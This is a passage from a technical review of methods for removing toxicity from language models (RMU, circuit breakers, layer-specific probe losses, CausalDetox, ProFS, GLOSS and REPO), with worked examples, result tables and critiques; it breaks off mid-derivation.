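Timing may also matter, because instructions for making a drug take many sentences, while an insult can be a single word. A model that breaks down after the first few words of the instructions has revealed very little. But with a prompt such as "You are such a piece of", the model picks the obscenity before it has written anything toxic, so disrupting the activations after that word is too late. To prevent it, the method would have to detect that the prompt itself is dangerous, even when its words are harmless.

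Unlike DPO, neither method trains the model towards a benign alternative. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector, and circuit breakers push them towards anything perpendicular to the original. Nonsense is an acceptable answer when the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, but someone detoxifying a model usually wants it to continue the text politely. The lack of a benign alternative explains the unreadable output better than it explains the remaining toxicity, because gibberish should generally score low on toxicity. RMU's toxicity score of 0.363 suggests that it often failed to disrupt the toxic continuation, or that toxic words survived among the nonsense.

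Researchers have proposed more meaningful targets for the activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU's random direction for giving no control over meaning. Its variant moves activations mainly along the dimensions that matter most for the forget set. This makes the disruption more selective, but the loss still contains no example of what the model should write instead. Zou and colleagues suggested rerouting activations towards a refusal or the end-of-text token, but left both to future work. Ending the text early would at least be a tolerable response to an abusive prompt.

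The deepest difficulty is probably that both methods try to remove the whole activation, while toxicity is a manner of speaking found across many topics. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, one for topic and one for toxicity, and started at (3, 1). The ideal edit would move it to (3, 0), keeping the topic and removing the toxicity. But the cosine between (3, 0) and the original is 0.95, so the circuit-breaker loss would hardly fall. Moving to (−1, 3) would bring the loss to zero, although the topic would be lost and the toxicity tripled. A loss that measured only the toxicity coordinate would be lower for the ideal edit, but computing it requires knowing which direction in activation space represents toxicity.

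## Training activations off a toxicity direction at several layers

A loss that changes only the toxic part of an activation must specify that part's direction. Atil and colleagues estimate this direction with a separate linear probe at each of nine layers, then train the model to minimise the component of its activations on toxic text along each layer's direction.

Atil and colleagues developed this method after an objective designed to remove dangerous knowledge had reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They argue that knowledge and toxicity take different forms inside the model. Earlier studies trace the recall of a fact to particular tokens and layers, and later training leaves these locations largely unchanged. Toxicity is a tendency, and DPO can suppress it while leaving intact the value vectors that contribute to it. They conclude that unlearning needs a different loss for each goal. The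 SPUNGE results of Kadhe and colleagues also support this view.

### One probe per layer

For each chosen layer i, Atil and colleagues train a logistic-regression probe on the original model's activations, which gives a toxicity direction wᵢ. The probe uses only the last token of each text. Lee and colleagues had averaged over all tokens, but last-token probes separated toxic from non-toxic text better.

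The probes are trained on about 10,000 human-labelled texts from TRuST, a dataset assembled from five earlier collections (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025, *Something Just Like TRuST*). The dataset's definition of toxicity covers hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment.

Let hᵢ(x) be the activation at layer i for the last token of a toxic text x. The forget loss is

L_forget = average over toxic texts of Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) · wᵢ)²

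Each term is zero when the activation is perpendicular to that layer's toxicity direction. The gradient of one term with respect to the activation is 2(h · w)w, so the term pushes the activation only along w. In the earlier example, the activation is (3, 1) and the second coordinate is toxicity, so w is (0, 1). The gradient is (0, 2), and the loss reaches zero at (3, 0), where the topic coordinate is unchanged.

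Squaring the dot product puts the minimum of the loss at a dot product of zero. Without the square, training could keep lowering the loss by making the dot product more negative. Squaring also makes the gradient on the activation proportional to the dot product, so the gradient is four times as large for a product of 4 as for a product of 1, and equally large for 4 and -4.

Because of that symmetry, training moves a toxic text with a dot product of −2 up to 0, which the probe scores as more toxic. Polite text doesn't necessarily have a dot product of zero, either. A logistic probe estimates the probability of toxicity as σ(w · h + b), where b is a constant, so at zero the estimate is σ(b) for every text. The loss therefore hides toxicity from the probe without training the model towards the activations of polite text.

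### Learning how much to retain

The retain loss is the average of 1 − cos(h, h₀) over Wikitext, where h₀ is the original model's activation. It penalises changes in an activation's direction but not in its length. The total loss is L_forget + αL_retain, as in RMU.

Atil and colleagues found that the best α varied greatly between models, so they adjusted it during training with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that here favours values followed by a lower total loss. The final values were 0.41 for Olmo3-7B, 5.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, 43 for Llama-3.1-8B and 78 for Mistral-7B.

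Judging α by the total loss favours weaker retention, however, whether or not the model is losing its general ability. The retain loss is never negative, so for any given model, a smaller α gives a lower total.

### Results on four models

Atil and colleagues applied the loss to the toxic half of ParaDetox at three early, three middle and three late layers. They trained for two passes through the data, which took about an hour on up to four GPUs. On the challenge prompts, toxicity fell by 6–24%, depending on the model.

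They combine toxicity and general ability into one number, S-unlearning. If T is toxicity and R is MMLU accuracy, both from 0 to 1, then

S = (1 − T) × (R − 0.25) / 0.75

The second factor is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and 1 for a model with a perfect score. A model that avoids toxicity only because training has ruined it therefore scores 0.

A model with a toxicity of 0.36 and an MMLU accuracy of 65% would score 0.64 × 0.533 = 0.34. If its toxicity fell to 0.19 and its accuracy stayed the same, its score would rise to 0.81 × 0.533 = 0.43.

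| Model | Unmodified | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Layer-specific probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Llama's scores match the example, and 65% is a typical MMLU accuracy for that model, so its toxicity probably fell by about 17 percentage points. This suggests that the range of 6–24% is also in percentage points. A relative fall of 24% from 0.36 would have raised Llama's score only to 0.39.

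The other three models gained only 0.02 or 0.03 in S-unlearning. Mistral's small gain is surprising, because Atil and colleagues say that it and Llama improved the most. A large fall in toxicity can produce such a small rise only if general ability also fell. For example, if Mistral started at 60% on MMLU and its toxicity fell by 15 points, its MMLU accuracy would have had to drop to about 56%.

Neither version of RMU scored above the unmodified model on toxicity, but RMU was a weak baseline here. On hazardous knowledge, it also left the S-unlearning scores unchanged for Llama and Qwen, and clearly improved them only for Mistral (from 0.28 to 0.40). Li and colleagues had good results with RMU on that task using other models, so poor settings may explain some of its failure on toxicity.

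The new method also differs from RMU in both the target of the loss and the number of layers. Atil and colleagues don't report running RMU at the same nine layers, which would have shown how much the probes themselves contribute. The results are good evidence that the new method reduces toxicity, but weaker evidence that toxicity needs a different kind of objective.

The learned α is not a reliable safeguard. Atil and colleagues used the same procedure in their own method for unlearning dangerous knowledge, and Llama's S-unlearning score fell from 0.29 to 0.00. Since the unmodified model scored well above zero, Llama's MMLU accuracy almost certainly dropped to chance.

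They did not compare their method with DPO or NPO, although the polite rewrites in ParaDetox could have supplied preference pairs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's toxicity on the same challenge prompts by about 25 points. The two studies used different scorers, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect the probe method to beat DPO.

TRuST also supplied the training data for the classifier that scored the outputs. A model could therefore improve its score partly by avoiding what these annotators labelled as toxic. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the BERT classifier was right on 79% of held-out texts. A second scorer would have helped, and so would a measure of fluency, since MMLU can't detect a model that answers exam questions normally but responds to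 toxic prompts with gibberish.

### How many layers, and which ones

In Atil and colleagues' experiments on Llama, training at one or two layers left toxicity close to its original level. Training at three or more reduced it further on average, though adding a layer didn't always help. Toxicity differed so much between groups of the same size that the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number. The best groups tended to include middle and late layers.

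The low similarity between the probes could explain why training at one layer is not enough. If two layers' toxicity directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing the component along the first still leaves 87% of the second's length. Later layers can also write toxicity back into the residual stream after training removes it at an earlier layer.

Some of the difference between probes may be noise, since each one fits 4,096 weights to about 10,000 texts. Comparing two probes trained on different samples at the same layer would show how much is noise. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) found that some, but not all, toxic directions in GPT-2 were very similar across layers.

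The losses at individual layers also complicate the explanation. They fell fairly consistently on Mistral, but the late-layer losses rose sharply on Olmo, and some passed 80 on Qwen, which corresponds to a typical dot product of about 9. Toxicity fell in Olmo and Qwen even though their late layers were not becoming perpendicular to the probe directions, so the method must work partly in some other way, at least in these two models.

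Research on factual knowledge has led to different advice about layers. *KUDA* (2026) recommends consecutive layers over scattered ones. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) chooses a layer for each input, because the point at which the model has formed its answer varies widely. These results support treating knowledge and toxicity differently, but the methods differ too much to compare directly.

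Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* that training wherever toxicity is easiest to detect can fail. They trained decoders that turn intermediate activations into word predictions, counted the toxic words at six types of site in each layer, and subtracted a toxicity direction at the most toxic sites of each type.

In Llama-3-8B, editing MLP outputs reduced toxicity the most, by 34%, even though they showed the least toxicity. MLP inputs showed a lot of toxicity, but editing them made the model's output more toxic. Editing the input to attention worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in Llama. Six types of site are too few to establish a general rule, but anyone applying a multi-layer method to a new model should test several choices of layer.

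### CausalDetox: choosing attention heads

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, select attention heads instead of layers. A head is one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, and a typical 7–8B model has 1,024 of them. Ranking heads by how accurately a probe can read toxicity from them may pick out heads that register toxicity without affecting what the model writes. CausalDetox instead ranks them by an estimate of the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS):

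PNS = P(toxic if the feature is present, and non-toxic if it is absent)

Nobody can observe the same text both with and without the feature, so Wang and colleagues use a lower bound that they can estimate from ordinary data. They first compress the activations of all the heads into 32 numbers, meant to capture shared influences such as topic and style. They then fit a linear model that predicts whether a text is toxic from these numbers and one head's output. For text j, let sⱼ be the head's contribution to the prediction and tⱼ the contribution of the shared influences, both measured from their averages. The head's score is proportional to

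Σⱼ (sⱼ² + 2sⱼtⱼ) = Σⱼ [(sⱼ + tⱼ)² − tⱼ²]

The right-hand side is how much the prediction varies with the head included, minus how much it varies from the shared influences alone. This difference is a correlation adjusted for context, and it measures a causal effect only if the 32 numbers capture everything that influences both the head and the label. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have fully identified the causes.

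Setting a head's output to zero tests its effect more directly. In Llama-3-8B, doing this to the 36 heads with the highest PNS scores lowered toxicity on prompts derived from ToxiGen by 16.4% and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1. Doing it to the 36 heads with the most accurate probes lowered toxicity by only 4% and raised perplexity to 30.5. The heads ranked highest by PNS therefore seem to matter more for toxicity than those with the most accurate probes.

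Wang and colleagues use the selected heads in two ways. Steering adds the average difference between non-toxic and toxic activations to each head during generation. Fine-tuning changes the heads' weights to increase their PNS scores, with a KL penalty to protect fluency. The table gives Detoxify scores for Llama-3-8B on the ToxiGen prompts.

| Intervention | Heads | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
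| None | – | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| Steering | 18 | 0.238 | 12.9 |
| Steering | 36 | 0.183 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 0.220 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 36 | 0.231 | 13.6 |
| Both | 18 | 0.201 | 14.2 |
| Both | 36 | 0.169 | 13.0 |

Fine-tuning alone reduced toxicity by at most 12%. That drop of 0.030 is smaller than the reported spread of 0.034 in the unmodified model's score, so it may not be a real effect.

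Unlearning is also an odd name for this fine-tuning. Atil and colleagues train activations to carry less information about toxicity, whereas increasing a head's PNS score makes its output more informative about toxicity. In a plot of one head's activations, toxic and non-toxic text are further apart after fine-tuning. Concentrating toxicity in a few heads could make steering more precise, which fits the results for fine-tuning and steering combined. But it doesn't explain why fine-tuning alone should make the model less toxic.

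The evidence for steering is stronger. Across four models and three datasets, steering heads chosen by PNS gave lower toxicity than steering heads chosen by probe accuracy in all 12 comparisons, though many of the gaps were small. Two of the researchers also rated Llama's outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced each text. The share they judged toxic fell from 24.0% to 18.4%, a drop of about three texts. Steering 36 heads lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 51.4% to 46.7%.

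Selecting heads may work less well in larger models. Pettyjohn and colleagues flagged heads by the toxic words their decoders found. They traced about 35% of the toxic signal in Llama-3-8B to five heads, but only about 10% in Llama-3.3-70B. Switching off 15 flagged heads lowered the 8B model's toxicity by 16.7%. In the 70B model, it worked no better than switching off 15 heads at random, though this test used only 40 prompts.

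## ProFS and GLOSS: removing toxic directions from the weights

Atil and colleagues train a model to keep its activations away from a toxicity direction at several layers. ProFS and GLOSS have the same aim but don't require training. Each method calculates a small set of toxic directions from example sentences, then edits the MLP weights once so that the neurons can no longer add to the activations along those directions. The edited model has the same architecture and speed as the original.

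### Projecting out a direction

Let v be a toxic direction of length 1 (in this section, v is not a neuron's value vector). The part of an activation h that lies along v is (v · h)v, and projection subtracts it:

h − (v · h)v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then v · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the toxic part is 2v = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so it is perpendicular to v.

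In matrix form, the remainder is (I − P)h, where P = vvᵀ and I is the identity matrix. If P is instead the sum of vvᵀ over several perpendicular directions, the same formula removes them all at once.

In ProFS (projection filter for subspaces), Uppaal and colleagues apply I − P to the value vectors instead of the activations. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so if every value vector is perpendicular to v, the output is too, however strongly each neuron fires. If individual toxic neurons are switched off instead, the remaining ones can still add up to v. The guarantee covers only the edited MLPs, so attention and the unedited layers can still add a component along v.

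### How ProFS finds the directions

Uppaal and colleagues use 500 of the synthetic pairs that Lee and colleagues made. At each layer, they stack the differences between each pair's toxic and non-toxic activations as the rows of a matrix D.

The next step, centring, protects ordinary language. The average non-toxic activation, μ, corresponds to commas and words such as "the" and "and". Toxic and non-toxic sentences contain this component in different amounts, so subtracting their activations doesn't fully cancel it. Uppaal and colleagues therefore project μ out of every row of D. Without this step, GPT-2 medium's toxicity score was 0.099 rather than 0.268, but its perplexity was 94.9 rather than 32.5 and it wrote fragments of nonsense.

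Singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in D. The first is the direction whose squared dot products with the rows of D have the largest sum, and each later one maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to those before it. Uppaal and colleagues compute a separate set of directions for each layer, and remove the top two in GPT-2 medium and the top ten in larger models.

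Editing layers 15–24 of GPT-2 medium lowered toxicity from 0.480 to 0.268, but editing layers 1–10 raised it to 0.746. The main differences in how early layers represent sentences probably have little to do with toxicity, so removing them damages the model in some other way.

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with DPO on five models, giving DPO 2,000 pairs. Detoxify scored the continuations of the challenge prompts.

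| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, DPO | Perplexity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.480 | 0.364 | 0.268 | 29.70 | 29.86 | 32.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.425 | 0.364 | 0.304 | 7.49 | 7.52 | 7.99 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.260 | 8.22 | 8.38 | 8.83 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.465 | 0.453 | 0.435 | 14.67 | 14.37 | 13.83 |
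| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.437 | 0.374 | 13.24 | 13.96 | 14.53 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO on four of the five models, but its perplexity was also higher on four. Its average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tests stayed within one point of the original model's on all four larger models.

However, DPO does much better with more data and training. Yang and colleagues, using the same scorer, trained GPT-2 medium with DPO on the full set of 24,576 pairs and lowered its toxicity by 61%. The reductions here were 44% for ProFS and 24% for DPO. ProFS therefore lowers toxicity more than a small DPO run does, but probably not more than a full one. It is also faster, taking 16 seconds with 500 pairs on one GPU, compared with 187 seconds for DPO.

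DExperts, which uses two additional models to adjust each prediction during generation, lowered GPT-2's toxicity further, to 0.139. But it raised the perplexity of the generated text from 18.5 to 26.4, whereas ProFS raised it to 19.0, and it needs the extra models every time the main one runs.

ProFS doesn't seem to erase knowledge about toxic language. After the edit, Mistral 7B could still describe the history of a common swear word and explain why slurs hurt people. This is useful in a model that has to discuss abuse, but it also shows that the model can still produce an obscene word when the prompt contains it.

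### Fifty pairs, and labels the wrong way round

To find out how much data each method needs, Uppaal and colleagues varied the number of pairs on GPT-2 medium.

| Pairs | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.479 | 0.407 |
| 50 | 0.474 | 0.306 |
| 100 | 0.461 | 0.286 |
| 500 | 0.376 | 0.268 |
| 1,000 | 0.376 | 0.266 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS achieved 82% of the reduction that it achieved with 500, while DPO had barely changed the model.

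Fifty pairs may be too few for larger models, though. GLOSS starts from the same kind of difference matrix. *Projecting Out the Malice* reports that 50 pairs lowered toxicity only from 0.427 to 0.391 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.452 to 0.428 on Qwen3-8B. Most of the improvement on both models came as the number of pairs increased from 100 to 500.

Uppaal and colleagues also flipped the labels of some of the 500 pairs, so that the toxic sentence counted as the non-toxic one.

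| Labels flipped | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.376 | 0.268 |
| 10% | 0.421 | 0.265 |
| 30% | 0.458 | 0.268 |
| 50% | 0.514 | 0.282 |

When a pair's labels are flipped, DPO trains the model to prefer toxic text, which works against the correctly labelled pairs. With half the labels flipped, the model ended up slightly more toxic than the original.

ProFS hardly changed because it does not depend on the sign of a difference. Singular value decomposition finds directions that depend only on DᵀD, which is the sum of ttᵀ over all pairs, where t is a pair's row in D. Flipping a pair turns t into −t, which leaves the sum unchanged because (−t)(−t)ᵀ = ttᵀ.

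The sign of the resulting direction doesn't affect the projection either. In the example above, replacing v with −v = (−0.6, −0.8) changes the dot product with h from 2 to −2, so the part to subtract is −2 × (−0.6, −0.8), which is still (1.2, 1.6).

The rise from 0.268 to 0.282 is within the variation between runs. The centring step may also contribute to it, because μ is the average over whichever sentences are labelled non-toxic.

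ProFS is robust to flipped labels because it doesn't identify which end of a direction is toxic, but it therefore removes both ends, including the contributions of neurons that push the model away from toxicity, which DPO strengthens. Flipped labels are also an unusually easy kind of noise for ProFS to handle. If neither sentence in a pair is toxic, or the two differ mainly in topic, the pair adds a row that points in an irrelevant direction, and ignoring the sign doesn't correct this.

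### Is ProFS a denoised form of DPO?

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS resembles a single step of DPO with the noise filtered out. They assume that the activations for a toxic sentence and its non-toxic counterpart have the form

x_tox = aμ + Bf + Cg + noise

x_ok = a′μ + Cg + noise

The columns of B are toxic directions, and the columns of C are context directions, such as topic. The vectors f and g hold the amount of each direction in the sentence, and the numbers a and a′ set the amount of μ. Subtracting x_ok from x_tox cancels the context, centring removes μ, and singular value decomposition then recovers the toxic directions, with accuracy limited by the noise.

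For DPO, they consider a toy language model with a single weight matrix W, in which the raw score of token y is e_y · Wx. The first DPO step changes W in proportion to the average, over all pairs, of

e_ok x_okᵀ − e_tox x_toxᵀ

where e_ok and e_tox are the output-layer vectors for the next non-toxic and toxic tokens. (The paper's own formula labels the toxic continuation as the preferred one, which reverses the sign.) Substituting the assumed forms of x_tox and x_ok gives a toxic term, −e_tox(Bf)ᵀ, mixed with terms for context, frequent words and noise. DPO needs many pairs to average out the unwanted terms, whereas ProFS isolates the toxic directions first.

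This is a plausible reason why ProFS needs less data, but it depends on strong assumptions. Real networks are non-linear, and DPO takes many steps and changes the weight on each pair as it goes. The argument also assumes that the two sentences in a pair share exactly the same context, but in one synthetic pair, the same opening about a television advertisement continues with a president's son in one sentence and a rapper in the other.

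In the algebra, the DPO step changes how W responds to inputs along the toxic directions, while ProFS changes the MLP's output along them. The derivation therefore shows that the two methods are analogous, but not that they are equivalent.

Uppaal and colleagues also tested the connection between ProFS and DPO on GPT-2. They calculated the first DPO gradient for the value vectors at each layer and measured how much of its norm lay in the ProFS directions. In a random matrix, two directions out of 1,024 would hold about 4% of the norm. The share in the real gradients was much higher, especially in later layers, and grew as they increased the number of preference pairs from 8 to 128.

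DPO and ProFS therefore push the weights in partly the same directions, but at every layer less than half of the DPO gradient lay in those shared directions. Calling ProFS "denoised" assumes that the rest of the gradient is noise, and the paper doesn't report whether DPO would reduce toxicity as much without it.

### GLOSS: pooling directions across layers

GLOSS (global toxic subspace suppression) replaces ProFS's separate directions for each layer with one set for the whole model. A *subspace* contains all the combinations of a set of directions, so two perpendicular directions produce a plane. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *GloSS over Toxicity*, and most of the same researchers published an updated account in January 2026, *Projecting Out the Malice*.

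Turning off individual value vectors reduces toxicity only slightly, which motivates removing a subspace instead. In the 2026 paper, the researchers zeroed the activations of the 500 value vectors most aligned with a toxicity probe. Toxicity fell by just 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Yang and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they patched 256 toxic neurons in GPT-2.

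This happens because other value vectors can combine to produce the same direction. Suppose toxicity is the direction (0, 1), and two neurons have the value vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the toxic direction, so a search for the most toxic vectors might miss both. But if the neurons fire equally, their sum is (0, 2), which points exactly in the toxic direction. Projection would turn the vectors into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and no combination of those could produce toxicity.

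ProFS already projects in this way, but the researchers argue that it often picks the wrong directions. They found the top direction at each layer of Qwen3-0.6B and looked up the tokens it promotes most. These were mostly obscenities at layers 21 and 22, but they included "ratified" at layer 12 and "Conference" and "Broadcasting" at layer 27. When a layer's MLP contributes little to toxicity, the largest differences across 500 pairs of sentences may simply reflect the sentences' topics.

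GLOSS therefore filters the directions in three steps:

1. It takes the top few candidate directions from each layer, as ProFS does.
2. It scores each candidate by the share of its most promoted tokens that appear on a list of bad words, and keeps those whose scores are well above the average.
3. It combines the selected directions using principal component analysis, which finds a smaller set of perpendicular directions that captures most of their variation.

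The edit then projects this one set of directions out of the MLP output weights in every layer from a chosen starting layer onwards. The final subspace has 7 dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8 out of 4,096 in Qwen3-8B.

The list of bad words biases GLOSS towards explicit vocabulary, and some of the directions GLOSS selects are broader than toxicity. One of Llama's main directions promotes "male" and "female" as well as sexual terms. The list would also miss a stereotype written in polite language, although the researchers suggest that a classifier could replace the list.

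### GLOSS against DPO and ProFS

*Projecting Out the Malice* compares the methods on the challenge prompts, again using Detoxify. GLOSS and ProFS each used 500 pairs, while DPO used 2,000. Fluency here measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences, so a higher score means less repetition.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency | Qwen3-8B toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
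|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.427 | 9.71 | 5.442 | 0.452 | 10.60 | 5.414 |
| DPO | 0.275 | 10.71 | 5.284 | 0.392 | 11.28 | 5.406 |
| ProFS | 0.296 | 11.59 | 4.243 | 0.317 | 12.47 | 5.246 |
| GLOSS | 0.245 | 11.16 | 5.165 | 0.253 | 11.38 | 5.351 |
| GLOSS without the bad-word ranking | 0.305 | 12.47 | 4.118 | 0.298 | 15.24 | 4.623 |
| Random directions removed | 0.413 | 12.57 | 4.506 | 0.462 | 13.83 | 4.821 |
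| Self-examination | 0.248 | 9.71 | 5.437 | 0.243 | 10.62 | 5.414 |

GLOSS beat ProFS on all three measures for both models. Its advantage over DPO was large on Qwen3-8B, where DPO lowered toxicity by only 13%. On Llama, GLOSS lowered toxicity by 0.03 more than DPO, but DPO had better perplexity and fluency. On a second set of about 1,500 longer English prompts, GLOSS had a clearer lead on both models. It lowered Llama's toxicity score from 0.643 to 0.161, while DPO lowered it to 0.293.

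Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect on toxicity, so the choice of directions matters. But removing seven random directions out of 4,096, which should contain only about 0.17% of a vector's squared length, raised Llama's perplexity by 29%, more than removing the toxic directions did. Until someone explains this increase, the control is poor evidence that GLOSS does little damage to the rest of the model.

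Without the ranking step, GLOSS still pools directions across layers, but its toxicity scores of 0.305 and 0.298 are close to those of ProFS. GLOSS's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from discarding irrelevant directions rather than from sharing one set between layers. Applying the bad-word filter to ProFS one layer at a time would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

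*Self-examination*, in which the model rates its own answer, worked about as well as GLOSS. If the rating passes a threshold, the model tries again up to three times, then refuses to answer. Toxicity scores were 0.248 on Llama and 0.243 on Qwen3-8B, with almost no change in perplexity because the weights stay the same. The method takes extra computation, and anyone running an open model can switch it off. But it may be the better choice for a company that controls its own service.

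Some of the sample outputs also suggest that a lower score can come from changing the subject. One prompt breaks off as a woman describes a man who "shoved his hand". The original Llama continues with a sexual assault, while the edited model continues with a theft, in which the man reaches into her bag and goes through her wallet. The score falls from 0.879 to 0.121, but a report of an assault is not abusive in itself.

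Other evidence suggests that edits like these can have side effects. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 papers on methods that need no gradient training. In their own tests, methods that act on activations or weights often lowered general ability. ProFS was the only surveyed method that edits weights, so this finding may apply more to steering than to projection.

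### Do all layers share the same toxic directions?

GLOSS is based on the assumption that one subspace can describe toxicity throughout the model. Atil and colleagues (2026), however, argued that a single shared direction is not enough, because most pairs of their layer-specific probes in Llama-3.1-8B had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

In their 2025 paper, Duan and colleagues made the strongest version of the sharing claim, that the toxic subspace is shared across all layers. They ranked GPT-2's directions by the bad-word score and found that the top five were nearly identical. But all five came from layers 14 to 21, and directions chosen because they promote the same swear words are likely to be similar. The 2026 paper reports more mixed results.

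Both papers also try to show that a toxic direction from a middle layer works at other layers. The researchers took the average activation x at the first or last layer, added 100 times the toxic direction d, and used the model's output matrix E to see which tokens this promoted. The promoted tokens changed from ordinary words to obscenities. But E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed, and Ed promotes obscenities whatever layer x comes from. With a large enough multiple of d, the test would succeed at any layer, even one that represents toxicity differently.

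The probe results are compatible with a weaker claim, that later layers share a few toxic directions. Two directions in the same plane can be perpendicular and so have a cosine similarity of zero. GLOSS removes a seven-dimensional subspace from Llama, so probes at different layers could point in different directions within it.

GLOSS finds the largest differences in MLP outputs, while a probe finds the direction in the whole activation that best separates toxic from non-toxic text. That direction depends on how the rest of the activation varies. Suppose toxicity shifts the average activation by (1, 1) at two layers. At the first layer, the second coordinate has nine times the variance of the first in ordinary text, and at the second layer the reverse holds. If the coordinates vary independently and follow normal distributions, the best probes point along (9, 1) and (1, 9). Their cosine similarity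 is only 0.22, even though toxicity shifts the average activation equally at both layers.

In any case, comparing directions may not be a reliable way to compare meanings. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), which studies how a model's features change with depth, says that features with similar meanings should point in similar directions, because each layer adds to the same residual stream. But it adds that the stream's organisation may change over several layers, in which case the similarity of two directions would not reflect the similarity of their meanings.

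Both findings can therefore hold in the layers that GLOSS mainly edits. On Llama, its edit starts at layer 15 of 32, and Atil and colleagues also found that the probes were more alike in late layers. The idea that a single toxic direction runs through the whole network doesn't fit the probe results, and there is little independent evidence for it.

A direct test would measure how much of each Llama probe's length lies in the seven-dimensional GLOSS subspace. A random direction would have about 4% of its length there. A much larger share at every layer would support a global subspace, while a share near 4% in the early layers would suggest that only the later layers share one.

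## REPO: using preference pairs to erase the difference between toxic and benign activations

Representation erasure-based preference optimisation (REPO) trains a language model until a small classifier, the *discriminator*, can no longer detect from the model's activations whether a text is toxic. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues train the discriminator alongside the model. ProFS, GLOSS and Atil and colleagues' layer-specific probes determine their toxic directions before changing the model. REPO's discriminator keeps learning as the model changes, so it can detect toxicity that disappears along one direction and reappears along another.

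REPO had lower toxicity scores than DPO, NPO, RMU and circuit breakers in the researchers' comparison, but its lead over DPO was small on unfamiliar prompts.

### The discriminator and the retain loss

REPO uses preference pairs only as labelled examples. Despite its name, it doesn't use DPO's loss or the Bradley–Terry model. For each pair, the language model processes the prompt once with the non-toxic continuation and once with the toxic one. The discriminator then receives the activation of every token after the last layer.

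The discriminator is a two-layer network with 16 hidden neurons. For GPT-2 medium it has about 16,400 parameters, compared with 355 million in the language model, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of training. Let D(h) be the probability it gives that activation h comes from a toxic sequence. Its loss is

L_disc = average over tokens of −log D(h) in toxic sequences and −log(1 − D(h)) in benign ones

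A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every token has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and a perfect one has a loss of zero.

The discriminator trains to lower this loss, and the language model trains to raise it. A *gradient reversal layer* between them allows both in a single calculation. It passes activations to the discriminator unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −1 before passing it back to the language model. The technique comes from domain-adversarial training (DANN), a method for making a classifier's internal features look the same for two sources of data.

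To see what this does to one activation, write D(h) = σ(s(h)), where s(h) is the discriminator's raw score for toxicity, and let d be 1 for a toxic sequence and 0 for a benign one. The gradient of the token's loss with respect to h is

(D(h) − d) ∇s(h)

After the reversal, training pushes h along this vector instead of against it. For a toxic token with D = 0.7, the factor is −0.3, so the push lowers the toxicity score. For a benign token with D = 0.3, the factor is +0.3, so the push raises it.

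The discriminator loss therefore pulls the two kinds of text towards each other, and on its own it would make benign text look more toxic. The retain loss is there to prevent this:

L_retain = average over tokens in benign sequences of the KL divergence between π and π₀

Here π is the next-token distribution of the model being trained, and π₀ is that of the reference model. The loss compares the full distributions at each token, so it penalises changes to the probability of every possible next token, including those that don't appear in the text.

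One training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of pairs and build the benign and toxic sequences.
2. Run the language model on them, then compute L_retain on the benign sequences and L_disc on both kinds.
3. Update the discriminator to lower L_disc.
4. Update the language model along the negative of α∇L_retain − (1 − α)∇L_disc.

The paper defines α in two incompatible ways. The algorithm multiplies the retain loss by α, as above, but the list of settings describes α as the weight on the discriminator loss. Both GPT-2 models used α = 0.2, so the retain loss counted either a quarter as much as the discriminator loss or four times as much. Anyone reproducing the method would have to try both. For Gemma, α was 0.5, so the two definitions agree.

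Unlike DPO and NPO, REPO has a natural stopping point, which is when toxic and benign activations have the same distribution. No discriminator could then do better than guessing, and the pushes on the activations would cancel on average. The loss matches the two sets of activations as a whole, without pairing particular toxic tokens with particular benign ones.

### Position by position

The two sequences in a pair start with the same prompt. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations are identical until the continuations diverge. At a shared position, the discriminator sees the same activation once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and the two factors add up to

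(D − 1) + (D − 0) = 2D − 1

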